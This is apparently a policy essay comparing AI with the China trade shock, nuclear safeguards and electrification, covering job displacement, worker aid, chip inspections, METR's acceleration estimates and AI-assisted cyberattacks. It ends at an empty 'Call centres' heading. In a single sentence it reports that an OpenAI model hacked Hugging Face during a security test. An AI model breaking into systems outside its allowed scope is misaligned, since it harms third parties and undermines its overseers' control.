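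Jason Furman (2026), who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, estimates in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* that about ten people with AI could do most of what the council's staff of 35 did when he ran it. Those staff ranged from recent graduates to established academics. He treats whether AI should replace them as a separate question, since junior staff learn by doing the work. His estimate is a judgement about one unusual office, but it suggests that the effects of AI could extend to workers who are among the most highly educated.

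In *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Autor warns young professionals about "the illusion of competence". Beginners who rely on AI for work they don't yet understand may find it harder to acquire the skills that would protect them later.

An average can also hide a large group who would struggle. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) assesses that capacity using workers' savings, age, local opportunities and range of skills. Of 37.1 million highly exposed workers, 26.5 million were in occupations whose workers could generally cope well with changing jobs, which supports EIG. But 6.1 million, mostly in clerical and administrative work, had little capacity to adapt, and 86 percent of them were women. This group is about as large as the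 one EIG counts as highly exposed to Chinese imports.

EIG also considers whether AI could displace far more people, far faster, than most forecasts suggest. The first of its two main replies is that replacing millions of workers would require an enormous amount of computing hardware, and data centres take time to build. Prices of information-processing equipment were already rising at their fastest pace since 1959. This is a good reason to doubt a collapse within months, but a weaker one over several years, as companies build more data centres and find ways to do the same work with less computing.

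EIG also replies that monetary policy would work better than it did against the China shock. A central bank sets one interest rate for the whole country, so it could do little when the damage was concentrated in a few towns. If AI reduced spending everywhere, lower rates could encourage people and companies to spend again. This should prevent some of the secondary job losses, such as waiters being laid off because office workers stop eating out. But cheaper borrowing doesn't restore demand for skills that employers can now buy from an AI company, and it makes AI equipment easier to finance. EIG concedes that if AI upended the labour market overnight, comparing it with the China shock or any other historical shock would be pointless.

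### Torsten Slok's hopeful precedent

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, thinks AI will resemble the China shock and considers this good news. In Apollo's *Is AI the New China Shock* (2026), he argues that national unemployment stayed low after 2001 because growth in services, exports and new businesses offset the factory job losses. Cheaper Chinese parts also helped American companies grow. He expects AI to create more jobs than it destroys, and notes that half of job growth since 1980 came from occupations that did not exist then. Rogelberg cites his example of radiology, where AI has automated parts of the work but the number of active American radiologists has grown by about 10 percent in a decade.

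Slok is right that the country as a whole gained from trade with China. But the unemployment rate is a poor measure of the losses, because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, as many did in the exposed areas. Lower prices did not compensate everyone either. Stanford SCCEI's *The China Shock and Its Enduring Effects*, a summary of the 2021 research, reports that 82 local labour markets, with 6.3 percent of the American population, ended up with lower real incomes, even with a high estimate of how much Chinese imports had reduced prices. New occupations also do little for a 55-year-old clerk if they take twenty years to appear and go to younger people in other families.

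Autor rejects the parallel for another reason. Chinese imports forced American manufacturers to cut their prices, whereas AI will make many firms more productive. He expects AI to displace workers who perform certain functions, without wiping out particular industries or regions. The politics may also differ, because a furniture maker and its employees could lobby together against imports, but an employer that profits from replacing its staff with AI has no reason to join them in opposing it.

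### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962, after President Kennedy argued that people hurt by foreign competition should not bear the full burden of a policy that helped the country. The programme offered workers income support, free training and relocation payments, and later help with health insurance. Workers first had to show that they had lost their jobs because of imports, and officials approved no applications for more than six years.

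Congress loosened the rules for Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1974, and the government certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration took a harder line, and the approval rate fell from 81 percent in 1980 to below 15 percent in the next two years. The programme was much too small when Chinese imports surged. As many as 2 million people lost their jobs to the China shock in the early to mid-2000s, but the programme covered only about 130,000 workers a year from 2004 to 2006, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. Leibenluft reports that those who got help often waited months or years for it.

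Researchers disagree about how much the programme helped the people it reached. A 2012 evaluation by the research firm Mathematica compared participants with other unemployed workers. After four years the participants had almost caught up in employment and earnings, but they had not made up for the time they spent in training. Mathematica put the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant.

The economist Benjamin Hyman reached a more favourable conclusion in 2018. Some Labor Department investigators approved many more petitions than others in the same industry, so whether a group of workers got help depended partly on luck. Hyman used these differences to compare similar workers over a longer period. Those who got help and retrained gave up about $10,000 in income during training but earned about $50,000 more over ten years. The gains faded in states where training was short. Hyman's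 result is more persuasive because people who choose to apply for aid may differ from those who don't, and because Mathematica's four years included the recession after the financial crisis. The programme's main failing was that it didn't reach most of the people it was meant to help.

The U.S. Department of Labor has accepted no new petitions for that programme since 1 July 2022, when the programme's legal authority lapsed. Some workers with approved petitions also lost their entitlement because their employers had not laid them off by that date. They included about 1,925 Electrolux employees in Tennessee, according to the department's *TAA Termination Fact Sheet*. The United States therefore has less standing capacity for an AI shock than it had for the China shock.

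Some people want to rebuild Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). Representative Linda Sánchez's bill, the *TAA Modernization Act* (2026), would reopen the programme to petitions, and GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* recommends exploring a version for automation that could grow with the number of people affected. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* opposes "Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders" and would instead strengthen ordinary unemployment insurance, since nobody knows which workers will need help.

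The case for the second approach is stronger. Customs officials record imports, but no agency records which tasks a company has handed to AI, and a company may blame AI for layoffs it would have made anyway. The causes may also overlap. Huang (2026) warns in *The China Shock in the AI Era* that Chinese manufacturing and AI could strain economies together, and an official might then have to decide which of them closed a factory's design office. Leibenluft would make most help available to all displaced workers and add extra support for those with particular difficulties. He would also presume that people in high-risk occupations qualify, so that they don't have to wait for an investigation.

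### Wage insurance, regional aid and taxes

Wage insurance pays people who accept a new job at lower pay. The American version, for workers over 50, paid half the difference for up to two years, with a total limit of $10,000. A worker whose annual pay fell from $45,000 to $35,000 could receive $5,000 a year, reaching the limit after two years. Hyman and two colleagues compared workers just above and just below the age cutoff. Eligibility raised the chance of being employed by 8 to 17 percent over the first two years, and total earnings by $18,000 over four years. The payments brought in more revenue than they cost.

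Wage insurance has the best record of any of these tools, and it would suit an older office worker who can find another job, but only at lower pay. Under the old limit, however, it would do little for a lawyer whose pay falls from $150,000 to $80,000, and it pays nothing to people who can't find work.

Regional aid has little track record because governments spent so little on it. A fund for areas that lost jobs after the 1993 trade agreement with Mexico and Canada received less than $45 million and took more than three years to start paying out. A broader scheme became law in 2009, but Congress had repealed it by 2012. Regional aid may also miss the people who lost their jobs, since newcomers took most of the work when the towns recovered. If job losses from AI are as spread out as EIG expects, regional aid will matter less than help for individuals.

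Tax changes could pay for the rest. The 1974 law created a trust fund that was supposed to grow with imports, but no administration put it into operation. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) discusses higher taxes on consumption, on the most profitable multinational companies and on "tokens", the units of text that AI models process. The case for acting early is that governments raise much of their revenue from wages, so if AI shifts income from workers to the owners of companies, revenue will fall just as more people claim benefits. But a consumption tax also falls on the unemployed, and a token tax would make a hospital pay more for useful AI tools as well as for those that replace its clerks.

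The United States did raise one tax, the tariff. According to Autor and colleagues, the tariffs of 2018–19 raised consumer prices and did not bring the promised factory jobs. Yet voters in the protected areas became more likely to support President Trump in 2020. A government could likewise win votes by restricting AI without helping people who had lost their jobs.

### Australia's experience

Samaras cites Australia as a country that managed globalisation better. The Labor governments of Bob Hawke and Paul Keating, in office from 1983 to 1996, cut trade barriers while investing in education, universal healthcare and the "social wage", public benefits that unions accepted in return for pay restraint. He credits these policies with sparing Australia the populist upheavals of the United States and Europe.

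*The Impact of Growth in Manufactured Imports from China on Employment* (Blanco, Borland and colleagues, 2021) estimates that Chinese imports eliminated between 53,200 and 78,900 manufacturing jobs in Australia from 1991 to 2006, or 5.3 to 7.5 percent of the manufacturing workforce. The American loss of 1.5 million jobs over a similar period was about 8.5 percent, so the difference is fairly small. *The dragon down under* (Coelli, Maccarrone and Borland, 2021) finds that Australian workers adjusted partly by moving to other regions, but unemployment also rose in the affected areas and some people left the workforce.

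Australia also sold China the iron ore and coal that Chinese industry needed, an advantage that no welfare policy could supply. Germany sold China machine tools and cars, and German export jobs offset some of the losses to imports. The populist, anti-immigration party One Nation won nearly 23 percent of the vote in Queensland's 1998 state election, two years after Keating left office.

Samaras's claim is most convincing on healthcare. Australians who lost their jobs kept their public health cover, while many Americans had insurance only through their employers. The claim is less convincing on income support. Wiltshire and Chang, in *AI is coming. Prepare for the worst*, call Australia's unemployment payment "punitively low" and suggest that the government consider insurance linked to a worker's previous pay, which many other rich countries have.

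## AI as nuclear technology and AI as electricity

Globalisation hurt people slowly enough that governments could have compensated them, but people who compare AI with nuclear technology fear sudden harm that no payment could undo. They want governments to control the dangerous materials and sites in advance, which assumes a state strong enough to do so. People who compare AI with electricity expect companies to take decades to put it to full use, and think ordinary regulators, courts and standards bodies can deal with most problems as they appear. A government that accepted the nuclear comparison might license the training of large models, while one that accepted the electricity comparison would put more effort into helping hospitals and schools use AI safely.

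### How nuclear safeguards work

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Within a year Congress had given the federal government ownership of the country's fissile material. International control took much longer. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to let the IAEA check that nobody is diverting material from power stations and laboratories to bombs.

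These checks, called safeguards, resemble an audit. A government declares all its nuclear material and gives the agency the design of each plant that handles it. The plant's operators keep accounts of what arrives, what leaves and what remains. Inspectors visit to count items, weigh and sample material, and review the recordings from their cameras. They also put seals on stored material so that they needn't measure it again each time. Then they calculate

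missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30, it should have 110 left. If inspectors find 109, one kilogram is unaccounted for. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so one kilogram would lead to questions but not a crisis, and it may only be a measurement error. Such errors are a bigger problem at large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year, an error of 1 percent is 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs.

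Inspectors also have to detect missing material before someone can make it into a bomb. Someone with separated plutonium could turn it into bomb components within weeks, so the agency aims to detect its loss within about a month. Spent reactor fuel needs chemical processing first, so the agency allows about three months. Both targets are based on estimates of how quickly the material could be used in a weapon. Few AI proposals set a target for detecting a problem by estimating how soon it could cause harm.

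The IAEA can't punish a country, but its board can refer one to the UN Security Council, which decides what to do. Its audits also don't reveal material that a government never declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme while they were checking its declared sites. In 1997 the agency's board approved an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and test for traces of undeclared work, but only in countries that accept it. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a nuclear bomb three years later.

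### Counting chips instead of plutonium

Training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips, and supporters of the nuclear comparison would count them. Companies would declare their chips and the data centres that house them. Inspectors would check serial numbers, seal idle machines and look for signs that someone was training a large model without declaring it.

The inspectors would need a counterpart to the 8 kilograms of plutonium: the number of chips that would be dangerous to lose track of. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, achieves in a large training run. Thomas's private regulator would begin with models that took 10²⁶ calculations to train. To train one in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, a developer would need

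10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips.

Chips are in some ways easier to audit than plutonium. Inspectors can count them without measurement error, and only a few companies make the best ones. A site with 32,000 of them would be difficult to hide because it would draw about 45 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of homes. But the number of chips needed to train a given model keeps falling, whereas physics fixes the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a model that needed 32,000 chips would need only about 3,600 after two years, and inspectors would have to watch many more sites.

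Hatz reports two further limits, which Girish Sastry and colleagues acknowledge even though they favour controls on chips. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive. Nuclear technology also has no close equivalent to releasing a trained model's weights, the numbers that make the model work. Monthly inspections might catch a 90-day training run but would be far too slow to stop someone copying the finished weights.

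Others in Hatz's review are more hopeful. They think governments could reduce the difficulties of checking an AI treaty to a level arms inspectors have handled before, if they focus on hardware and develop the methods in advance. That seems plausible for preventing a secret attempt to build the most capable model. Counting chips would help much less with a slightly older model already on thousands of computers.

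### The case for the nuclear comparison

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI to nuclear technology based on their consequences, because both could fail in ways that nobody can reverse. Supporters of the comparison don't need AI to behave like uranium. According to Hatz, many researchers choose nuclear history because they know of no better precedent for a technology that could cause global harm.

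Many of the lessons writers draw from nuclear history are warnings. Toby Ord studied the Manhattan Project and found that Soviet spies obtained its secrets despite the security at Los Alamos. He concludes that AI developers should not put off safety work until they have a secret lead over their rivals, because the lead would probably be too short.

In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control the world's dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading. If they are right, China is unlikely to accept an AI treaty that would make an American lead permanent, however good its inspections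 are.

Some proposals borrow more directly from nuclear strategy. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could deter one another from rushing to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the AI infrastructure it would require. This depends on each state knowing roughly how close its rivals are, and a training run is much harder to observe than a missile test. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" would have a group of countries regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI and restrict chip supplies to countries that don't join.

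Other researchers compare AI to nuclear power stations instead of nuclear weapons. One proposal would require developers to show that the risk is below a set level before they proceed, as nuclear operators must. Another would make developers liable for a catastrophe up to a limit, with compulsory insurance and possibly a government guarantee. These are among the more practical uses of the comparison because they don't require a treaty or a physical material that can be counted.

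Bremmer and Suleyman reject nuclear arms control as a model for AI because AI is privately owned and easy to copy. The main other difference is that AI has many ordinary uses. Few people have an innocent reason to own highly enriched uranium, but the same chips can train a hacking tool or translate a menu. In *The Path of Most Resistance*, Dumbacher (2025) observes that nuclear weapons are the most prominent comparison for strategists, but she expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most tasks, to follow the path of technologies that do not work by physical force.

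### How factories adopted electric motors

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. At the end of the century, electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not reach half until about 1920. People who expect AI to spread slowly still cite *The Dynamo and the Computer*, a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David that describes this delay.

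In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Owners arranged the machines around the shaft and often built upwards to keep the shaft short. O'Reilly recounts that when owners first electrified these factories, they replaced the steam engine with a giant electric motor. They kept the shafts, belts and layout, so they gained little.

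The larger gains came after engineers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order the work was done, put the whole factory on one floor and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this required new buildings and new ways of training and managing workers. An owner with a working steam plant had good reason to wait until it wore out. David attributed about half of the acceleration in American manufacturing productivity in the 1920s, some forty years after Edison's station opened, to the spread of electric motors.

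### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

The best-known version of the electricity comparison is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean that people can keep AI under control as a tool, and that its effects will depend on what institutions do with it. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

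"AI as Normal Technology" separates four stages that forecasts often treat as one. Invention produces a new AI method or model. Innovation turns it into a product, such as software that drafts a doctor's notes. Adoption is a hospital's decision to use that product. Diffusion is the spread of its use through the health system, which may require new job descriptions, insurance rules or laws. A laboratory can speed up invention without speeding up the other stages.

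Their evidence comes partly from uses where mistakes can do serious harm. The health-records company Epic sold a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help to a doctor who has not yet noticed the infection. Developers also needed over two decades to improve self-driving cars, because each round of learning on public roads had to be safe. By contrast, AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself.

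Kapoor and Narayanan also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, although its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Those figures are too old to describe AI use in 2026, but the distinction between trying a chatbot and changing how one works still matters.

This is why the two authors reject a sudden economic takeoff. Even if AI methods improved without limit, they argue, organisations would still have to redesign work, and much of the necessary knowledge is not written down. Some of it would require experiments on people, such as drug trials, which society rightly limits. They also expect the price of automated tasks to fall, so people will move to work that AI does not yet do.

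*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) suggests one way AI might differ from electricity. The light bulb raised productivity as it spread, and then the effect faded. The dynamo kept leading to further inventions, and the microscope made research itself more productive. The paper finds that generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope. If it behaves like a microscope, it could help engineers remove some obstacles to its own adoption, and forty years would be a poor guide to how long adoption will take. It would be less help with obstacles that come from law or from people's reluctance to change.

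Kapoor and Narayanan favour resilience over control as the aim of policy. Resilience means preparing society to limit the damage from a shock, wherever it comes from. They recommend more technical expertise in government, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, early-warning systems and help for software developers who use AI to find flaws. They think these measures would be useful whatever AI turns out to be. They also support open models, competition among developers and several regulators instead of one. They admit these last measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and advise governments to be ready to change course.

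### Tools that look natural and tools that look absurd

Accepting either comparison makes some policies look obvious and others look foolish, often before anyone has examined them.

| | AI as nuclear technology | AI as electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Look natural | Registers of chips, inspections of data centres, licences to train large models, secrecy, export controls, treaties | Product standards, liability, incident reports, regulators for each industry, training for workers, security help for hospitals and schools |
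| Look absurd | Publishing a model for anyone to download, encouraging more developers to compete, waiting for evidence of harm | An international inspectorate, licences for research, a secret national project, threats to sabotage a rival's data centres |

Electricity came under stricter control than the right-hand column implies. American insurers, who had to pay for electrical fires, helped write the first national electrical code in 1897. Wisconsin and New York put power companies under state commissions in 1907. In 1935 Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission power to break up the largest utility groups, and in 1948 Britain nationalized its electricity supply industry. So an official can believe AI is like electricity and still support strict regulation of AI companies.

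Nuclear institutions also took about as long to appear as electrical ones. The IAEA came 12 years after the first use of the bomb, and the treaty came after 25. The electrical code came 15 years after Edison's station, and the state commissions came after 25. These intervals depend on the starting dates chosen. The conventions on nuclear accidents came only after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. The American government acted within a year, in 1946, because it needed no other country's agreement.

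### Each side's answer to the other

In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call nuclear weapons an "anti-analogy" for AGI. Everyone could tell when the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the bomb had an immediate effect on the war. They argue that no test will show when a company has built AGI, and that announcing AGI would change little by itself. A Manhattan Project for AGI would therefore have no clear end point. This is a good argument against a national race to build AGI, but a weaker one against safeguards, because inspectors can count chips without agreeing on what AGI is.

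They also think control could easily fail. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and a government that relied on keeping AI in a few hands would be badly exposed if someone leaked a model or found a cheaper way to train one. If everyone depended on the same few models, a flaw in one would affect all its users, much as computer worms spread among Windows machines in the 2000s. Supporters of chip controls can answer that even a temporary barrier can be useful, because a few months' delay would give software companies time to repair flaws that a new model can find.

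Supporters of the nuclear comparison have a strong reply on speed. Factory owners had to rebuild before they profited from electricity, but a criminal can use a new AI model without reorganising anything. These supporters also doubt that governments can learn by trial and error from the most feared failures. Faulty wiring burned down one building at a time, so officials could improve the code after each fire, but an engineered pandemic might not give them that chance.

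The claim that AI's risks arise mainly when people deploy it, rather than while companies develop it, also looks weaker than it did in 2025. In 2026, an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face during a security test, so the hack did not depend on a hospital or bank adopting the model.

In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the writer Scott Alexander treats AI's ability to improve itself as central to the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They said that AI researchers were nowhere near such self-improvement, and that even if they achieved it, it would not overcome the external obstacles to building and using powerful systems. AI has since sped up AI research, so their first point has held up poorly. Their second point does not depend on the first, and is stronger for hospitals and law firms than for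 cyberattacks.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but says it does not follow that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. Although it rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's analogy, it says they may be right about policy for the opposite reason. It argues that because AI is abnormal, governments must not slow down defenders while attackers are getting faster.

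### What changed in 2026

Many researchers have compared AI to nuclear technology, and they have no single text to revise. Hatz finds that earlier work focused on the 1940s, when scientists were trying to prevent a catastrophe, while more recent work looks at the IAEA, the treaties and the regulation of power stations. Hatz warns that researchers may not be able to keep up with changes in which part of nuclear history is most relevant.

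The electrical comparison changed more visibly after the journalist Derek Thompson challenged it. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) agreed that AI was affecting jobs slowly, as a normal technology would. He disagreed about its danger because AI systems develop abilities that even their makers do not foresee, which he thought could justify stopping companies from selling some products.

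Narayanan and Kapoor answered him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They explained that slow adoption supports their forecast about jobs but not their views on misuse, since attackers need not wait for organisations to adopt anything. On misuse, they rely instead on the history of computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders gained more from these tools because they had better access to their own systems. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede that attackers had the advantage for a time, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and that AI will put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

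The forty-year delay in electrifying factories is evidence about how fast companies will reorganise work around AI, but not about how soon AI could be used to attack a hospital with outdated software.

Their position on controls also softened a little. In 2025 they had argued that export controls on chips would gain the United States only a few months over China, which mattered little if the benefits of AI took decades to spread. In 2026 they called the controls a modest intervention on which reasonable people could disagree, though a poor way to keep dangerous capabilities from becoming widely available. They also thought voluntary testing before release could give defenders more time. They still opposed licensing and restrictions on downloadable models, and asked supporters of strong measures to say where they would stop.

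They illustrate that worry with a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. The first draft would have made it a crime to describe bomb-making anywhere on the internet. The version that became law applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The example shows that legislators can narrow an excessive proposal, which is somewhat reassuring about AI laws. It is less relevant to executive orders, which don't pass through Congress.

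Makrehchi would use both comparisons. He would address the nuclear-like risks through audits, containment and liability, and the economic changes through investment in skills, infrastructure and competition. He thinks treaties like those for arms control may be too slow for AI. This division is sensible, but the two sets of tools can conflict. Publishing a model's weights promotes competition but makes containment impossible, so a government that accepts both comparisons still has to decide whether competition or containment matters more for that model.

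In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that, contrary to the usual assumption, treating AI like nuclear technology requires less state capacity than building resilience. They note that a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies, whereas resilience requires Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate and officials to reach thousands of poorly defended organisations. They write that "decades of accumulating veto points" have weakened the American state's capacity for this work, and that this makes drastic controls tempting.

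Electrification had a similar problem in the countryside. Private utilities saw little profit in running lines to farms, and in the mid-1930s only about one American farm in ten had mains power. The federal government set up an agency in 1935 to lend money for rural lines, and by 1953 more than nine farms in ten were connected.

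## How fast do AI problems move?

Electricity was a fast or slow technology depending on whether one counts its generators, customers, fires or safety codes. AI's capabilities, its use, the harm it does, official recognition of that harm and the law also move at different speeds, and people who disagree about how fast AI is moving often have different ones in mind.

### How fast the models improve

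Much of the best evidence on capability comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models. METR times people on a set of tasks, then works out the task length at which a model fails half the time. Shumer's doubling time of four to seven months refers to this measure, called the "time horizon".

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, added longer and more open-ended tasks. Models kept improving exponentially on some tasks but were weaker on tasks that require judgement, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). When METR asked models to design new AI tests, its staff considered none of the results useful.

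Some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take half an hour. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

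METR staff also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power and AI use. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

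The published part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had gained points on this index at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. "Twice as fast" here means that the models gained as many points in one year as they would have in two at the earlier rate, not that they became twice as useful or dangerous.

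METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the change, and guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why this would be a large contribution. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. In her simplified model, researchers find better training methods at a rate that depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments:

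rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power).

If computing power stays the same and the rate at which methods improve rises with the square root of labour, doubling that rate takes four times the labour. Better methods are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double, which would take four to nine times the labour. Cotra settles on about ten times, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. This estimate depends heavily on the square-root assumption, but it is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report.

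Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The public data also fit a less alarming explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's doubling could be the same one-off gain, a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* lends this some support, since three of its four measures sped up around when reasoning models appeared.

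The difference matters for governments because a one-off gain would leave progress fast but steady, whereas AI that speeds up AI research could make each year faster than the last. METR acknowledges that other factors probably contributed in late 2025, but it bases its view of the current pace partly on evidence that nostalgebraist has not seen. That makes METR's explanation more likely, though the 80 percent is still a guess.

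### OpenAI's pretraining data

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published a different measure. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Its loss is

loss = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *pₙ*) ÷ *n*,

where each *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gives the right piece a one-in-four chance is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely answers, so its "perplexity" is 4. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better.

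OpenAI tested 13 models on some of its own code that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that loss on this code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling about 2 percent a year to about 14 percent.

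Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more capable over those nearly three years. The gains came from later stages of training, which loss leaves out, so it would be a mistake to conclude that AI is now improving seven times as fast. Toby Ord also suspects that the sudden bend in the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of code.

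The drop may also reflect a backlog of research. gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then put two years of research into use at once. If so, the new rate won't last. Two broader indexes of AI capability show no matching break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers hypothesize that this may be because models differ in how well they use long answers.

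AI capability has grown roughly exponentially, like infections in a pandemic, but its doubling time of four months is about forty times longer than the three-day doubling time in the Covid-19 example.

### How fast people put AI to use

Spending on AI has grown almost as quickly as the time horizon. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. Its doubling time shortened from about seven months to four. Electric utilities in the 1880s, which had to wait for customers to rebuild their factories, did not grow this fast.

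But revenue measures what customers buy, and a few heavy users can account for much of it. It doesn't measure how much of their work AI can take over. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts of the length of tasks AI can complete with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the forecasts that extend METR's trend give lengths 33 times those in OpenAI's records and 41 times those in Google's.

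These two companies are among the best placed in the world to use AI, and even they find real work messier than a benchmark. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations adapt slowly. Electricity is a reasonable guide to how slowly, though forty years seems too long for a product whose sales double every few months.

### Cyberattacks

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks with AI tools since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models, or with illegally resold access to better models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

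Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than 7, so the daily rate rose nearly eightfold in roughly six months. If the rise was steady, reports doubled about every two months.

It is less certain how much of this is due to AI. The British agency described how attackers used AI but did not say what share of attacks involved it. In Japan, many of the breaches are "thought" to involve AI, which is weaker than a finding for each case. Reports can also rise for reasons unrelated to the number of attackers. One break-in at a shared supplier may lead dozens of its customers to report a breach, and companies may report more when hacking is in the news. The FBI has since issued a warning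 similar to the British one. It said on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

There is good evidence that criminals are using AI and that attacks have increased, but not yet enough to say how many of the extra attacks would have happened without AI.

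The British agency also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones but of the same kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. An epidemic of a known disease with an existing vaccine would be a closer match than Covid-19, because the onset is fast but the defence already exists, and the delay is in getting thousands of organisations to adopt it.

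### Call centres

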